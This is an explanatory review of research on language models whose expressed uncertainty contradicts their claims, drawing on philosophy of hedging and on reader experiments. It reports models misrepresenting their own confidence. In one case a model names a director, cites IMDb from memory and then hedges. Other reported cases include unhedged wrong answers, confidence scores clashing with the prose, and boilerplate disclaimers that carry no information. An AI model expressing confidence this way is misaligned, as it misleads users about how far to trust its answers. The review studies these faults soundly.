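# When a language model's stated uncertainty contradicts what it says

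## What can conflict with what in a hedged answer

Large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often include remarks in their answers about how sure they are, and those remarks do not always fit the rest of the answer. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. They asked OLMo2 13B, a small model from 2024 that anyone can download, who directed "Two of Us", and told it to put any uncertainty into words. The model answered that the director was John Henderson, "according to IMDb", and then added that it could not confirm this "with absolute certainty".

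The answer gives Henderson's full name, cites IMDb, the online film database, and then expresses doubt. Without the request for uncertainty, the same model named Bruce Beresford and expressed no doubt. Five samples from a retrained version of the model, which kept nearly the same spread of answers, produced four more names. The model evidently had no settled answer, so the doubt was justified and, if anything, too mild. A reader could fairly take a lack of "absolute certainty" to mean that Henderson very probably directed the film. Citing IMDb makes the problem worse, because the model was given only the question and looked nothing up, so it produced the source from memory, just as it did the name.

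An assertion is one claim within an answer that can be true or false by itself. That Henderson directed "Two of Us" and that IMDb lists him as the director are separate assertions, and the closing doubt might cover either or both. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "possibly" or "I think". A booster, such as "definitely", strengthens it. "Epistemic marker" covers both. George Lakoff's founding 1973 paper also counted words that make a statement less fuzzy as hedges (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*). The narrower sense is more useful for finding faults, because expressing too much doubt is a different fault from expressing too little.

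Stated confidence is how sure the model says it is, in words or as a number such as "70%". Decisiveness is how likely a reader would take an assertion to be true, from its wording alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduces the notion and illustrates it with a short answer about Barack Obama, which makes two assertions with different levels of decisiveness. The answer says without hedging that he is an American politician, then gives his birth year as 1961 with "I think" before it and "I'm not sure" after it. A plain declarative sentence can be highly decisive without any stated confidence.

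Intrinsic confidence is how firmly the model holds an assertion. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they usually estimate it by asking the same question again. The answers can differ because chatbots choose their words partly at random. Yona and colleagues sampled 20 further answers to each question and calculated the share that did not contradict the first. If the first answer was "born in 1961", then "probably 1955" contradicts it, but "August 4, 1961" does not. If five of the 20 answers contradict the first, the estimated intrinsic confidence is 0.75.

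There are other ways to estimate intrinsic confidence, and they can disagree. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared three of them on models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They tested one of these models, QwQ-32B, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. For the same reasoning, its average confidence was 0.82 when the estimate drew on the model's internal activations, 0.61 from word probabilities alone, and 0.70 from repeated sampling. Because estimates can differ this much, a gap of 0.1 between wording and intrinsic confidence is weak evidence of a fault, but a gap of 0.5 is much stronger evidence.

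### The kinds of conflict

The content of an answer can be too specific for its hedge. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses the example of Amelia Earhart's birth date, July 24, 1897. A model may be confident about the year but not the day. If it writes "I think she was born on July 24, 1897", the hedge covers the whole date, so the reader cannot tell that the model is confident about the year, and the exact day looks copied from a record. "She was born in 1897", with no hedge, would better match the model's confidence.

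These faults tend to occur in single claims within otherwise sound answers, so the claim is the right unit to examine. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) reports a run in which GPT-5.4 wrote long factual answers to 2,280 prompts. About 92% of the 11,705 claims in those answers were supported. Removing only the doubtful claims left 10,823 claims and raised the supported share to almost 99%, whereas withholding entire doubtful answers left only 7,365.

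A model's wording can also be more or less confident than its repeated answers justify. Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three of Google's Gemini models, all now long superseded. With an ordinary prompt, none of them hedged, even on questions where their repeated answers disagreed. One printed answer states flatly that Harold Pinter wrote the screenplay of "The Dress", while the answer to a prompt that encouraged hedging says it was "probably" Alex van Warmerdam. For the film "No Clue", the answers to both prompts named Carl Bessai as the producer, the first as plain fact and the second after "I'm not certain, but I believe". Two answers are far too few to establish that the model is sure of Bessai, but if twenty repeats all named him, the hedge would be needless and might lead a reader to discard a firm answer.

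A number may disagree with the prose. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested for this in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, using short puzzles. For example, a pencil is in the red, the white or the blue box, and it is not in the white one. Is it in the blue box? The correct answer is "it might be". The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such cases when it completed the answer in words, 27% when it had the option of writing "I don't know", and 80% when it had to give a confidence score from 1 to 5. The model could therefore answer "might" in one run and "5 out of 5" in another for the same puzzle.

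The 80% deserves some caution, though, because the prompt for the score asked for only a number, without an answer, and a 5 could conceivably express certainty that the clues leave the question open. Still, Terranova and colleagues found something similar with a different method. Across 23 small and medium-sized open models, stated percentages matched the share of correct answers on multiple-choice questions less closely than hedges did. The models also tended to give multiples of five.

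Doubt in the text may have no effect on what the model does next. An assistant might write that it is unsure which of two files is the old copy, and delete one anyway. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of mismatch in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining to answer, and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of ten points, answering scores better on average than declining only if the model is at least 91% sure. On Humanity's Last Exam, under penalties of ten points or more, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% but, like the other models tested, hardly ever declined.

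Finally, a model may put one general disclaimer over a page of flat claims. "I am not a doctor" does not literally contradict anything that follows it, but it applies equally to the sound advice and the dangerous advice, so the reader cannot use it to tell them apart. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, a study from late 2025, checked whether disclaimers at least appear more often on riskier answers, using ten invented cases of acute eye trouble. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share of potentially harmful ones. Ten cases cannot settle much, but they suggest the disclaimer was a decorative hedge, meaning one whose presence or strength gives the reader no information about the claim it accompanies.

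Readers do not seem to like general warnings either. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), respondents rated phrases like "AI can make mistakes" poorly and preferred a direct instruction to check the result. A disclaimer can even increase trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it made them more confident in the information.

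### Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

Each of these conflicts can occur within a single answer. To judge a model over many answers, researchers use three measures that are easy to confuse, and a model can do well on one while doing badly on another.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy over many answers. If a calibrated model attaches "80%" to a thousand answers, about eight hundred of them are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives a simple case of calibration without discrimination, in which a model writes "60% sure" under every answer and 60% of its answers are right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but a reader with ten of its answers, four of them wrong, can't tell from the stated confidence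 which four to doubt. Opening every reply with "I may be mistaken" also gives the reader no way to tell which answers are wrong.

A model's confidence scores can also discriminate well between right and wrong answers while being badly calibrated. If a model put 99% beside each right answer and 95% beside each wrong one, the scores would separate them perfectly, but the 95% answers would never be right. A user who knew this pattern could pick out the wrong answers, but anyone else would be badly misled. Terranova and colleagues found a milder version of this in real models. They compared raw text predictors with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, the further training that turns a predictor into an assistant. When they measured confidence from the models' probabilities and from agreement between samples, tuning generally improved discrimination and worsened calibration.

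The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured it for unprompted hedges. In May 2026 they put 142 factual questions to five downloadable models, among them Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question once in full and once with a key detail missing, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" Three quarters of the wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% against 40%), but the AUROC was only 0.56. The models hedged their wrong answers about as often when a missing detail forced them to guess as when the question was complete (27% against 22%, a difference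 that could be chance).

Even a well-calibrated model may have to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors if its confidence only moderately separates correct answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct ones.

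Faithfulness is agreement between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence for each assertion, and the usual score for it starts from the average gap between the two. Measuring faithfulness requires only the wording and the model's other answers to the same question, whereas measuring calibration and discrimination requires knowing the right answers. A model that writes "60% sure" every time will generally be unfaithful, because 60% is too weak when all twenty repeated answers agree and too strong when only five do. When a model is faithful, "I'm confident" means it would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm unsure" means it might well give a conflicting one.

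None of that makes the answer true. Yona and colleagues imagine a model trained on conspiracy channels that has learned a falsehood and is confident in it. Stating the falsehood flatly would faithfully express the model's confidence. A calibrated answer would be heavily hedged, which would misreport that confidence. Real models also make errors of this type. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts the mistakes of Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash by how one could detect them, and calls a mistake "entrenched" when a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample and assigns its words high probability. Neither asking again nor checking the word probabilities exposes an entrenched error. A second model with different training may catch it, provided it did not learn the same misconception.

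It is fair to object that a person who asks about a drug dose wants to know whether the dose is right, and has little interest in the state of the model. Yona and colleagues (2026) respond mostly by arguing from feasibility. They say a model may never be able to separate all its truths from its errors, but it already contains the information about its own uncertainty. That information helps the person only if the model's intrinsic confidence is related to whether its answers are true, which it is to some extent. The AUROC values they collect from earlier work, for various ways of extracting a model's confidence on factual questions, mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, while the spontaneous hedges that Sadi and colleagues graded reached 0.56. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but it suggests that models have a good deal of usable information about their own errors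 that their wording doesn't express.

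## Deciding whether a hedge really contradicts the claim

Looking for this fault usually starts with a single passage in which a model makes a claim and also expresses doubt. Often nothing is wrong with the passage, since people hedge frequently. *Hedged testimony*, by the philosopher van Elswyk, cites a 1982 study that found a hedge every fifteen seconds in some settings. The task is to pick out the passages where the doubt conflicts with the claim.

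Linguists use the word "hedge" for two things. Lakoff's hedges include phrases like "sort of", which make a category less exact. Someone who calls a penguin "sort of a bird" may be completely sure about penguins. In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) use the word only for phrases like "I think", which weaken the speaker's commitment to a claim without changing the claim itself. In a model's answer, "the bridge opened around 1961" works like Lakoff's phrases because it makes a vaguer claim, which the model could be quite sure of, whereas "I think the bridge opened in 1961" makes an exact claim with less commitment.

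Benton and van Elswyk argue that a plain statement presents the speaker as knowing what it says, and that a hedge weakens this commitment. They support this with examples. "Jane left the party but I don't know that she did" sounds absurd, while "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did" sounds normal. If the speaker instead follows the hedged claim with "indeed, I know that she did", it sounds strange, because someone who knows has no reason to hedge.

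Other philosophers set a different standard for assertion, such as reasonable belief or certainty, and the choice can change whether a passage counts as contradicting itself. In the John Henderson answer, for example, the model named him as a film's director and then wrote that it could not confirm this "with absolute certainty". If a plain statement presents the speaker as certain, the second remark contradicts the first. If it only presents the speaker as knowing, the remark withdraws very little, since most people would say they know many things they couldn't confirm with absolute certainty. The second reading seems closer to how people talk, and on that reading the answer doesn't contradict itself.

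Benton and van Elswyk argue that a speaker's responsibility for a claim depends on the epistemic position the speaker signals. "I think" signals something weaker than knowledge, so the speaker has less to answer for. They doubt that one rival family of theories can explain this. Those theories define assertion as committing to defend a claim, whatever the speaker's state of mind, so it is hard to see why signaling a weaker state of mind would reduce that commitment.

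It remains open whether a hedged statement is an assertion. If asserting something requires knowing it, then "Jane, I guess, left the party" breaks that rule, yet the speaker has done nothing wrong. This suggests that a hedged statement is a different act, such as guessing, but then there may be as many kinds of act as there are degrees of confidence. The label hardly matters for checking a model's answer, because "1961, I think" is true or false either way. It matters more that the answer makes a single weak commitment, so a reader who sees a full commitment and a contradiction has misread it.

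### When "might not" contradicts a claim

Some hedges do contradict the claim they accompany. In *Epistemic Modals*, Yalcin (2007) calls "It is raining and it might not be raining" an epistemic contradiction. It resembles a sentence from a puzzle by the philosopher G. E. Moore, "It is raining and I do not know that it is raining". Both sound absurd when someone says them, but they differ after the word "suppose". "Suppose it is raining and I do not know it" is easy to follow, since anyone can picture a person indoors with the curtains drawn, but "Suppose it is raining and it might not be raining" leaves the listener with nothing to picture. The same difference appears after "if".

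Moore's sentence describes a possible situation. It becomes absurd only when someone asserts it, because asserting the first half presents the speaker as knowing what the second half says the speaker doesn't know. Supposing isn't asserting, so the absurdity disappears when the sentence is merely supposed. Incurvati and Schlöder (2019) point out in *Weak Assertion* that the same explanation predicts that Yalcin's sentence should also improve after "suppose", but it doesn't.

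Treating Yalcin's sentence as a plain contradiction leads to an absurd result in ordinary logic. If "it might not be raining" contradicted "it is raining", then the second would have to be false whenever the first was true, so the possibility that it isn't raining would prove that it isn't.

Yalcin avoids this by evaluating sentences against both a possible world, meaning one complete way things could be, and a body of information, which he represents as the set of worlds it leaves open. The truth of "it is raining" depends only on the world, while the truth of "it might not be raining" depends only on whether the information leaves open at least one dry world. Both sentences can be true together, so the "might" sentence doesn't settle whether it is raining. But nobody can coherently suppose both, because what a person supposes holds in every world the supposition leaves open, and a "might"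 inside the supposition ranges over those same worlds. Supposing both would require a set in which every world is rainy and at least one is dry, which is impossible.

Mayr (2022), in *Epistemic Contradictions Do Not Threaten Classical Logic*, sets out the simplest pragmatic reply, which treats Yalcin's sentence like Moore's. A speaker who asserts that it is raining conveys knowledge of the rain, and "it might not be raining" is incompatible with that knowledge. Mayr accepts this explanation when the sentence is asserted on its own, but not when it follows "if", because then nobody has asserted that it is raining. He also objects to the logical consequences of semantic solutions like Yalcin's. Most of them give up proof by contradiction, and must then either accept that "it is raining" entails "it must be raining" or give up some instances of the law that either a statement or its denial is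 true.

His own proposal keeps classical logic. He argues that the sentence is consistent but that no one, not even an imaginary observer, could know it to be true. On his account, "might" depends on everything the relevant people collectively know, so if one of them knows that it is raining, "it might not be raining" is false. He also holds that people can't imagine something being true if nobody could know it from any point of view.

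Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Embedding Epistemic Modals*, also keep classical logic, but they argue that context often restricts "might" to possibilities in which the preceding clause is true. "Bob is in the pub and might be having fun" naturally means that he might be having fun in the pub. Read the same way, Yalcin's sentence means "it is raining, and in some of the possibilities in which it is raining, it is not raining", which is an ordinary contradiction.

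All these accounts treat the sentence as defective, so someone checking a model's answer can use the "suppose" test without deciding which account of the logic is right. "The bridge opened in 1961 and it might not have opened in 1961" fails the test, while "The bridge opened in 1961 and I have no source for that" passes because it is easy to suppose. Any fault in the second sentence lies in stating the date flatly without support.

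Failing the test is a fault in the wording, and the model's underlying confidence may still be coherent. Beddor and Goldstein (2018), in *Believing Epistemic Contradictions*, describe a burglar, Ari, who has watched a house for hours. She believes that it is empty and recognises that it might not be, yet "Ari believes the house is empty and might not be empty" makes her sound confused. In their account, belief takes a high degree of confidence and "might not" takes only a lack of certainty, so she can hold both attitudes, but she can't believe the two combined as a single piece of information. A model that gives 1961 in eighteen answers out of twenty is in much the same position, which "I believe it was 1961, but I might be mistaken" describes well.

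### What a hedge entitles the reader to believe

Van Elswyk considers what a hedged statement justifies a listener in believing. If someone asks which dog lay down, the answer "It was the corgi, I believe" is enough to justify believing that it was the corgi, but "It is possible that it was the corgi" is not. More generally, Van Elswyk holds that a statement alone entitles a listener to at most the position that the speaker signalled. A plain statement signals knowledge, "probably" signals that the claim is more likely than not, and "possibly" does little more than raise an option.

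The same limit applies when the hearer passes the claim on. If the hearer repeats "possibly the corgi" as "it was the corgi" and someone objects, the hearer can't refer them to the original speaker and has to defend the stronger claim alone. A student who copies a model's "possibly 1961" into an essay as "1961" is in the same position.

A model can also do this to its own claims. It may write in one paragraph that the bridge possibly opened in 1961, and in the next that "as a 1961 design, it lacks modern drainage". The second sentence presents the date as known, though the answer has given no further support for it. Each sentence would pass the "suppose" test on its own, so a checker has to keep reading after the hedge.

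The theory doesn't fully apply to language models, though. In van Elswyk's account, hearers are entitled to believe speakers because social norms, backed by blame and reputation, keep people from signalling more knowledge than they have. A chatbot has no comparable stake in a single answer. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested left most of their wrong answers unhedged, so a plain statement from them was a poor guide to what they knew. Van Elswyk's rule is safer as an upper limit on belief. A reader who sees "probably 1961" should treat 1961 as no more than probable on the model's word, and perhaps as less.

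### Judging one passage

The procedure that comes out of this has three questions.

1. What does the hedge cover? The answer depends on what the user asked. Benton and van Elswyk compare "Jane probably left the party" as a reply to "Who left?" and to "Who probably left?" In the first case "probably" weakens the claim that Jane left. In the second, the probability is the claim, and the speaker makes it with full commitment.
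2. Does it weaken commitment? A useful check, which van Elswyk describes, is to ask which challenge would be fair. After "it opened in 1961" a reader can ask "How do you know?" After "it probably opened in 1961" that question is out of place, and "Why is that probable?" fits better.
3. Does the rest of the answer treat the claim as settled? Look for flat restatements, for calculations that use the claim, and for advice that depends on it.

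A hedge contradicts a claim only if it applies to that claim and weakens it, while something else in the passage fully commits to the claim. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short history of a bridge, including the year it opened.

Suppose a user asks what year something opened and the model answers, "It probably opened in 1961." "Probably" applies to the year and weakens the model's commitment to it. The sentence doesn't contradict itself, so any contradiction has to come from the rest of the answer. If the answer continues "so it would have been about 43 when it closed in 2004", the doubt carries through, but if it continues "it closed in 2004 after exactly 43 years of service", the hedge conflicts with the calculation, which treats 1961 as certain. "It probably opened on 14 May 1961" wouldn't contradict itself either, although a reader might take such a precise date as a sign of confidence.

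Read literally, "It opened in 1961, though I may be wrong" comes very close to Yalcin's sentence, because being wrong here would mean that the bridge didn't open in 1961. Readers still make sense of it. In *Counterevidentials*, Caponetto and Marsili explain how people understand statements that a speaker follows with a reason to distrust them, such as "Mel broke your trophy—but I was drunk last night". The listener treats the second part as an amendment, which turns the assertion into something more like a guess. "But" and "although" help by signaling that something needs adjusting. Similarly, in "It is raining. It might not be raining", the second sentence seems to Mayr to take back the first.

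In "It opened in 1961, though I may be wrong," the hedge applies to the year and weakens the claim just made. This isn't a contradiction, provided that the answer doesn't later state the year as certain. If the next sentence is "The 1961 opening made it the oldest in the county," the answer contradicts its hedge by repeating the year without any doubt.

The order of the hedge and the claim also matters. Caponetto and Marsili note that if the speaker first admits to having been drunk and then says "But Mel broke your trophy", the admission no longer weakens the claim, and instead suggests that the evidence was good enough to convince even a drunk witness. "I have no way of looking this up, but the bridge opened in 1961" may have the same effect, so a checker shouldn't count it as a hedge on the date without asking how people read it. "I may be wrong, but" probably still works as a hedge when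 it comes first, because the formula is so familiar.

Suppose a user says that a bridge opened in 1951, and the model replies, "I think it might actually have been 1961." The hedge applies to the year and, on its face, weakens the correction a good deal. But people also hedge to be polite. Van Elswyk describes a speaker who softens a political claim because the listener is touchy about politics. The speaker signals less than they know, which Van Elswyk's norm permits because anyone who knows something also thinks it. The listener still loses out, because hearing only "I think" doesn't entitle them to anything stronger.

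You can't tell from the words alone whether the model was unsure or just being tactful. If the rest of the answer uses 1961 without reservation, the hedge was probably politeness. Repeating the question in new conversations, without the user's wrong date, gives better evidence. If the model says 1961 every time, the hedge understated its confidence, and "It opened in 1961, not 1951" would have served the user better. A person who knows a speaker's habits can correct for them, as van Elswyk allows, but most users haven't studied how a particular model softens its corrections.

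**"Some details here may be inaccurate."** The model ends its answer with this disclaimer, three paragraphs after stating flatly that the bridge opened in 1961. The disclaimer doesn't contradict the date, just as an author can stand by every sentence in a book and still admit in the preface that it must contain mistakes somewhere. But "some details" might include the year, the architect's name or the length of the span, so the reader can't tell which claim to doubt. No single claim is weakened, and "How do you know it was 1961?" is still a fair challenge. The disclaimer also comes late, when the model may have already used the date several times. The model should place the doubt next to the claim it concerns, or delete it if there is no such claim.

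### Hedges that cover nothing

Other phrases sound uncertain but don't specify what is uncertain. "The bridge's origins are deeply nuanced" contains no specific claim to doubt and no reason for doubt. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, calls this "performed hesitancy" and tries to count it. The category includes stock phrases about complexity, such as "admits no easy answers", and phrases like "from a certain perspective" that don't name the perspective. Bakhshi contrasts these with markers that tie a claim to evidence or indicate its strength, such as "judging by the biopsy results", "we measured" or "probably".

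The study, from April 2026, covers 225 argumentative texts. Experts wrote 75 and other people wrote another 75, all before November 2022 so that no chatbot could have helped. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are older than the leading models of late 2026, produced the remaining 75. The model texts had a normal amount of real hedging, with 24 grounded markers per hundred sentences, compared with 28 for the experts and 18 for the other people. But they had more empty hedging, with about 11 markers of performed hesitancy per hundred sentences, compared with about 6 in both human groups.

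The result is tentative, partly because a language model did the labelling and Bakhshi didn't formally check its labels against human coders. The categories also depend on wording. Any "may" or "perhaps" that expresses possibility counts as genuine, even if the model would give the same answer every time. "It depends on how one defines causation" counts as performed, though it can be the most useful sentence in an essay if the writer then gives the definitions. So the study measures how often certain kinds of phrase occur, not whether a model was unsure when it used them.

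The bigger problem is Bakhshi's prompt, which asked each model an open question and told it to take a position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. The human writers, who wrote for magazines and websites, weren't given these instructions. Bakhshi thinks the prompt probably increased the number of grounded markers and reduced the number of performed ones, so ordinary model prose would look worse. The opposite is at least as plausible, because a model that has to show uncertainty about an ethical question, with no measurements or sources to cite, can comply most easily by writing that the matter is complex. The instruction to engage with uncertainty might also explain why 24% of the model essays ended by leaving the question open, compared with 3% of the experts' essays. The study didn't give the same models the same questions without that instruction, which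 would have shown the direction of the effect.

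## Finding out what readers take from a mixed message

Close reading can show that a hedge conflicts with a claim, but finding out what people believe after reading both requires experiments on readers. A reader of the John Henderson answer, for example, may doubt the name or trust it. The most useful experiments vary the hedge and the detail separately, since otherwise nobody can tell which of the two swayed the reader.

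### Varying the hedge and the detail

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with 304 US adults. Each person judged 24 statements, half of them factual claims and half opinions from a Reddit debating forum. They used a slider from 0 to 100 to mark how likely a claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion. The slider could not be left at 50, so everyone had to lean one way. After marking a statement, they read an answer from an AI system and set the slider again.

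A language model wrote six versions of each answer. Three were short, with one fact and one source, and three were detailed, with at least two facts, two sources and two statistics. In each group, one version used hedges such as "I'm not sure", one used boosters such as "undoubtedly", and one used neither.

On average, hedged answers moved readers 10.6 points toward the AI's position, boosted answers 13.2 and plain answers 15.6. So hedging made answers less persuasive, and boosting made them no more persuasive than plain statements. More detailed answers also moved readers further. Wu and colleagues found no significant interaction between detail and tone, so they had no evidence that readers stop responding to detail once they have seen a hedge.

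Their regression also estimates the effect of the mixed message itself. Its baseline is the short, hedged answer, so the coefficient for detail, 3.7 points, is the effect of adding detail to a hedged answer. Removing the hedge from a short answer had an effect of 5.8 points. On these estimates, extra facts and sources restored nearly two thirds of the influence that the hedge had taken away. Each estimate has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the true share could plausibly be a third, or all of it. Readers of a hedged answer also had about 2.4 times the odds of changing sides when the answer was detailed.

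In the factual half of the experiment, the AI's answer was always right, so readers who followed the detail and discounted the hedge did well. The hedges did some harm, since readers moved away from the AI's position after about 23% of hedged answers, compared with under 18% of plain or boosted ones. The experiment can't show whether detail would also have led readers to discount a justified hedge and accept a wrong answer.

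Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, included wrong answers as well as right ones. They gave exam and trivia questions to GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now outdated, and chose sets of questions on which the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. The models presented each answer in nine versions, which varied in tone from "I am not sure" to "I am sure" and in length from a sentence of about nine words to an explanation of around a hundred. Each of 179 people read 40 answers, seeing only one version of each, and estimated the chance that each was right.

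Some of the long hedged explanations were themselves mixed messages. In answer to a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 wrote that it was not completely sure the carts shared a velocity, but ended by saying that they "would indeed" have the same one.

The hedges had a strong effect with all three models. But people also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of confidence. The long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their estimates, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. Presumably the models could explain a wrong answer about as fluently as a right one.

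Those AUROC values are low partly because the experimenters assigned the tone without regard to the model's confidence, so the hedges carried no information. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the tone matched the model's internal confidence. In that subset, readers separated right answers from wrong ones better than a comparison group who had read the models' default explanations and had an AUROC of about 0.6. This is encouraging for efforts to repair a model's hedges, because it suggests that readers can use a hedge that reflects the model's confidence. On the exam questions, though, people's own final answers became no more accurate, because they didn't know enough to replace the answers they doubted.

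Tone can also affect whether readers notice flaws in the content. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture of a social situation, a step-by-step explanation and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that accepts images, had written the explanations. The researchers planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail in most of the explanations and adjusted the tone with words like "might", "likely" and "definitely".

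People reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system hardly changed with tone, so a survey that asked only about trust would have missed the effect on error reports.

People flagged 39% of the explanations with an omission, 69% of those with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and about 15% of those with no flaw. The average across the three tones is about 46%, which is too low to cover only flawed explanations, so it probably includes the flawless ones. Hedging may therefore have made readers more likely to report errors, real or not, as well as better at finding them.

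### Why detail looks like knowledge

Research on human advisers, most of which predates chatbots, helps explain why detail persuades. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), the psychologists Yaniv and Foster described a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. If someone asks when a bridge opened, "some time in the twentieth century" is very likely to be right but nearly useless, while "1961" is useful but much easier to get wrong. People who received estimates often preferred a narrow one that missed the true value to a very wide one that contained it.

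A listener can also infer how much a speaker knows from how precise their estimate is. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in conversation expect one another to be informative and not to say things for which they lack evidence. If a careful speaker names an exact day only when they have good grounds for it, then hearing "14 May" is a reason to think they have those grounds. In *Show Me the Numbers* (2014), Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer found that people took precise estimates as a sign of confidence and were more inclined to turn to advisers who gave them.

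In "It probably opened on 14 May 1961", then, the exact day works against the "probably".

Inferring accuracy from precision only makes sense if the source chooses how precise to be. A kitchen scale displays 203.7 grams whether or not the last digit is accurate. Earlier work had found that a precise figure pulls people's own estimates toward it more strongly than a round one does. In *The Power of Precise Numbers* (2013), Zhang and Schwarz found that precision had no such effect when the numbers came from an automated procedure instead of a person.

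A chatbot is an automated procedure, but readers could treat it as a speaker because it writes in sentences, says "I", and answers questions the way a person would. The readers in the experiment by Wu and colleagues knew that an AI system had produced the answers, and detail still influenced them. They may have treated the system as a speaker, or they may have responded to the additional facts, sources and statistics in the detailed answers, which are reasons to believe a claim whoever or whatever presents them.

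Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) address the question more directly in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When the engine hedged with "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. The impersonal "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. If people regarded the engine purely as a procedure, the pronoun should hardly matter, so the result tentatively supports the view that they treat it as a speaker. However, finding a significant effect for one hedge and not the other doesn't prove that the two effects differ.

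Researchers could test whether readers treat a chatbot as a speaker by showing them "It probably opened in 1961" or "It probably opened on 14 May 1961" and telling them that the sentence came from a person, a chatbot or an automatic database lookup. If the exact day raises belief as much for the chatbot as for the person, readers are treating the chatbot as a speaker. Until someone runs this test, developers are safer assuming that readers do this. Developers who assumed the opposite would have an excuse to allow exact dates in answers the model isn't sure of, and a chatbot can produce a day as easily as a year whether or not it has grounds for either.

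### Whether people act on a hedge

A person can doubt an answer and still use it, so some experiments record choices instead of opinions. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used a trivia game in which an AI agent called Marvin helps players with the capitals of little-known countries. For each question, the player either relies on Marvin or says they will look up the answer later. Marvin's phrases came from models in use in 2023, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2.

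In the first experiment, 25 players saw only the opening words of each reply, such as "I think it's...", without the name of a capital city. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time after a booster and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time after a hedge. They relied on him nearly as often after plain openings such as "The answer is" as after boosters. Deleting "definitely" from a model's answers is therefore unlikely to make readers more careful, and the results of Wu and colleagues also suggest this.

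That experiment made it easy for people to act on a hedge. They saw no name or date that might have outweighed the doubt, and they could look up an answer without effort or losing points. The 90% is better read as an upper limit than as a prediction of what people do when they see a full answer.

The next experiments showed complete answers over 50 rounds and told players after each round how they had done. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored nothing. Each version had 25 new players:

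- With boosters only on right answers and hedges only on wrong ones, players soon learned the code. After about 20 rounds they relied on 99% of the boosted answers and about 1% of the hedged ones.
- With boosters on five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, players made the right choice 76% of the time in the faulty rounds. They reached only 86% in later rounds, when Marvin's wording was reliable again.
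- With hedges on five right answers during the first 20 rounds, they did worse at first, at 66%, but then recovered to 98%.

False boosters also made players more likely to rely on hedged answers. Players who saw them relied on 9% of hedged answers, compared with 3% in the first experiment, even though every hedged answer in their version was wrong. The groups were small, and Zhou and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of players to exclude people who weren't trying, so the remaining players were probably better at the game than most people would be.

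The same team extended the game in *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), with 50 people in each experiment and the answers hidden throughout. In one experiment, everyone played with two agents. The confident agent mixed boosters with middling phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", and the hesitant agent mixed the same middling phrases with outright hedges. Players relied on the middling phrases more often when they came from the hesitant agent (57.4% of the time, against 52.4%), even though they rated that agent as less competent (2.45 out of 5, against 3.35). This was presumably because the middling phrases were the most confident things the hesitant agent said.

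The five-point difference should be replicated before anyone relies on it. The reported significance test treats a thousand resampled averages for each agent as separate observations, which makes almost any difference look statistically significant. If the effect is real, fixing a model by training it to hedge more often would also change how readers interpret the phrases it already used, so a test of single sentences could give the wrong answer about the model as a whole.

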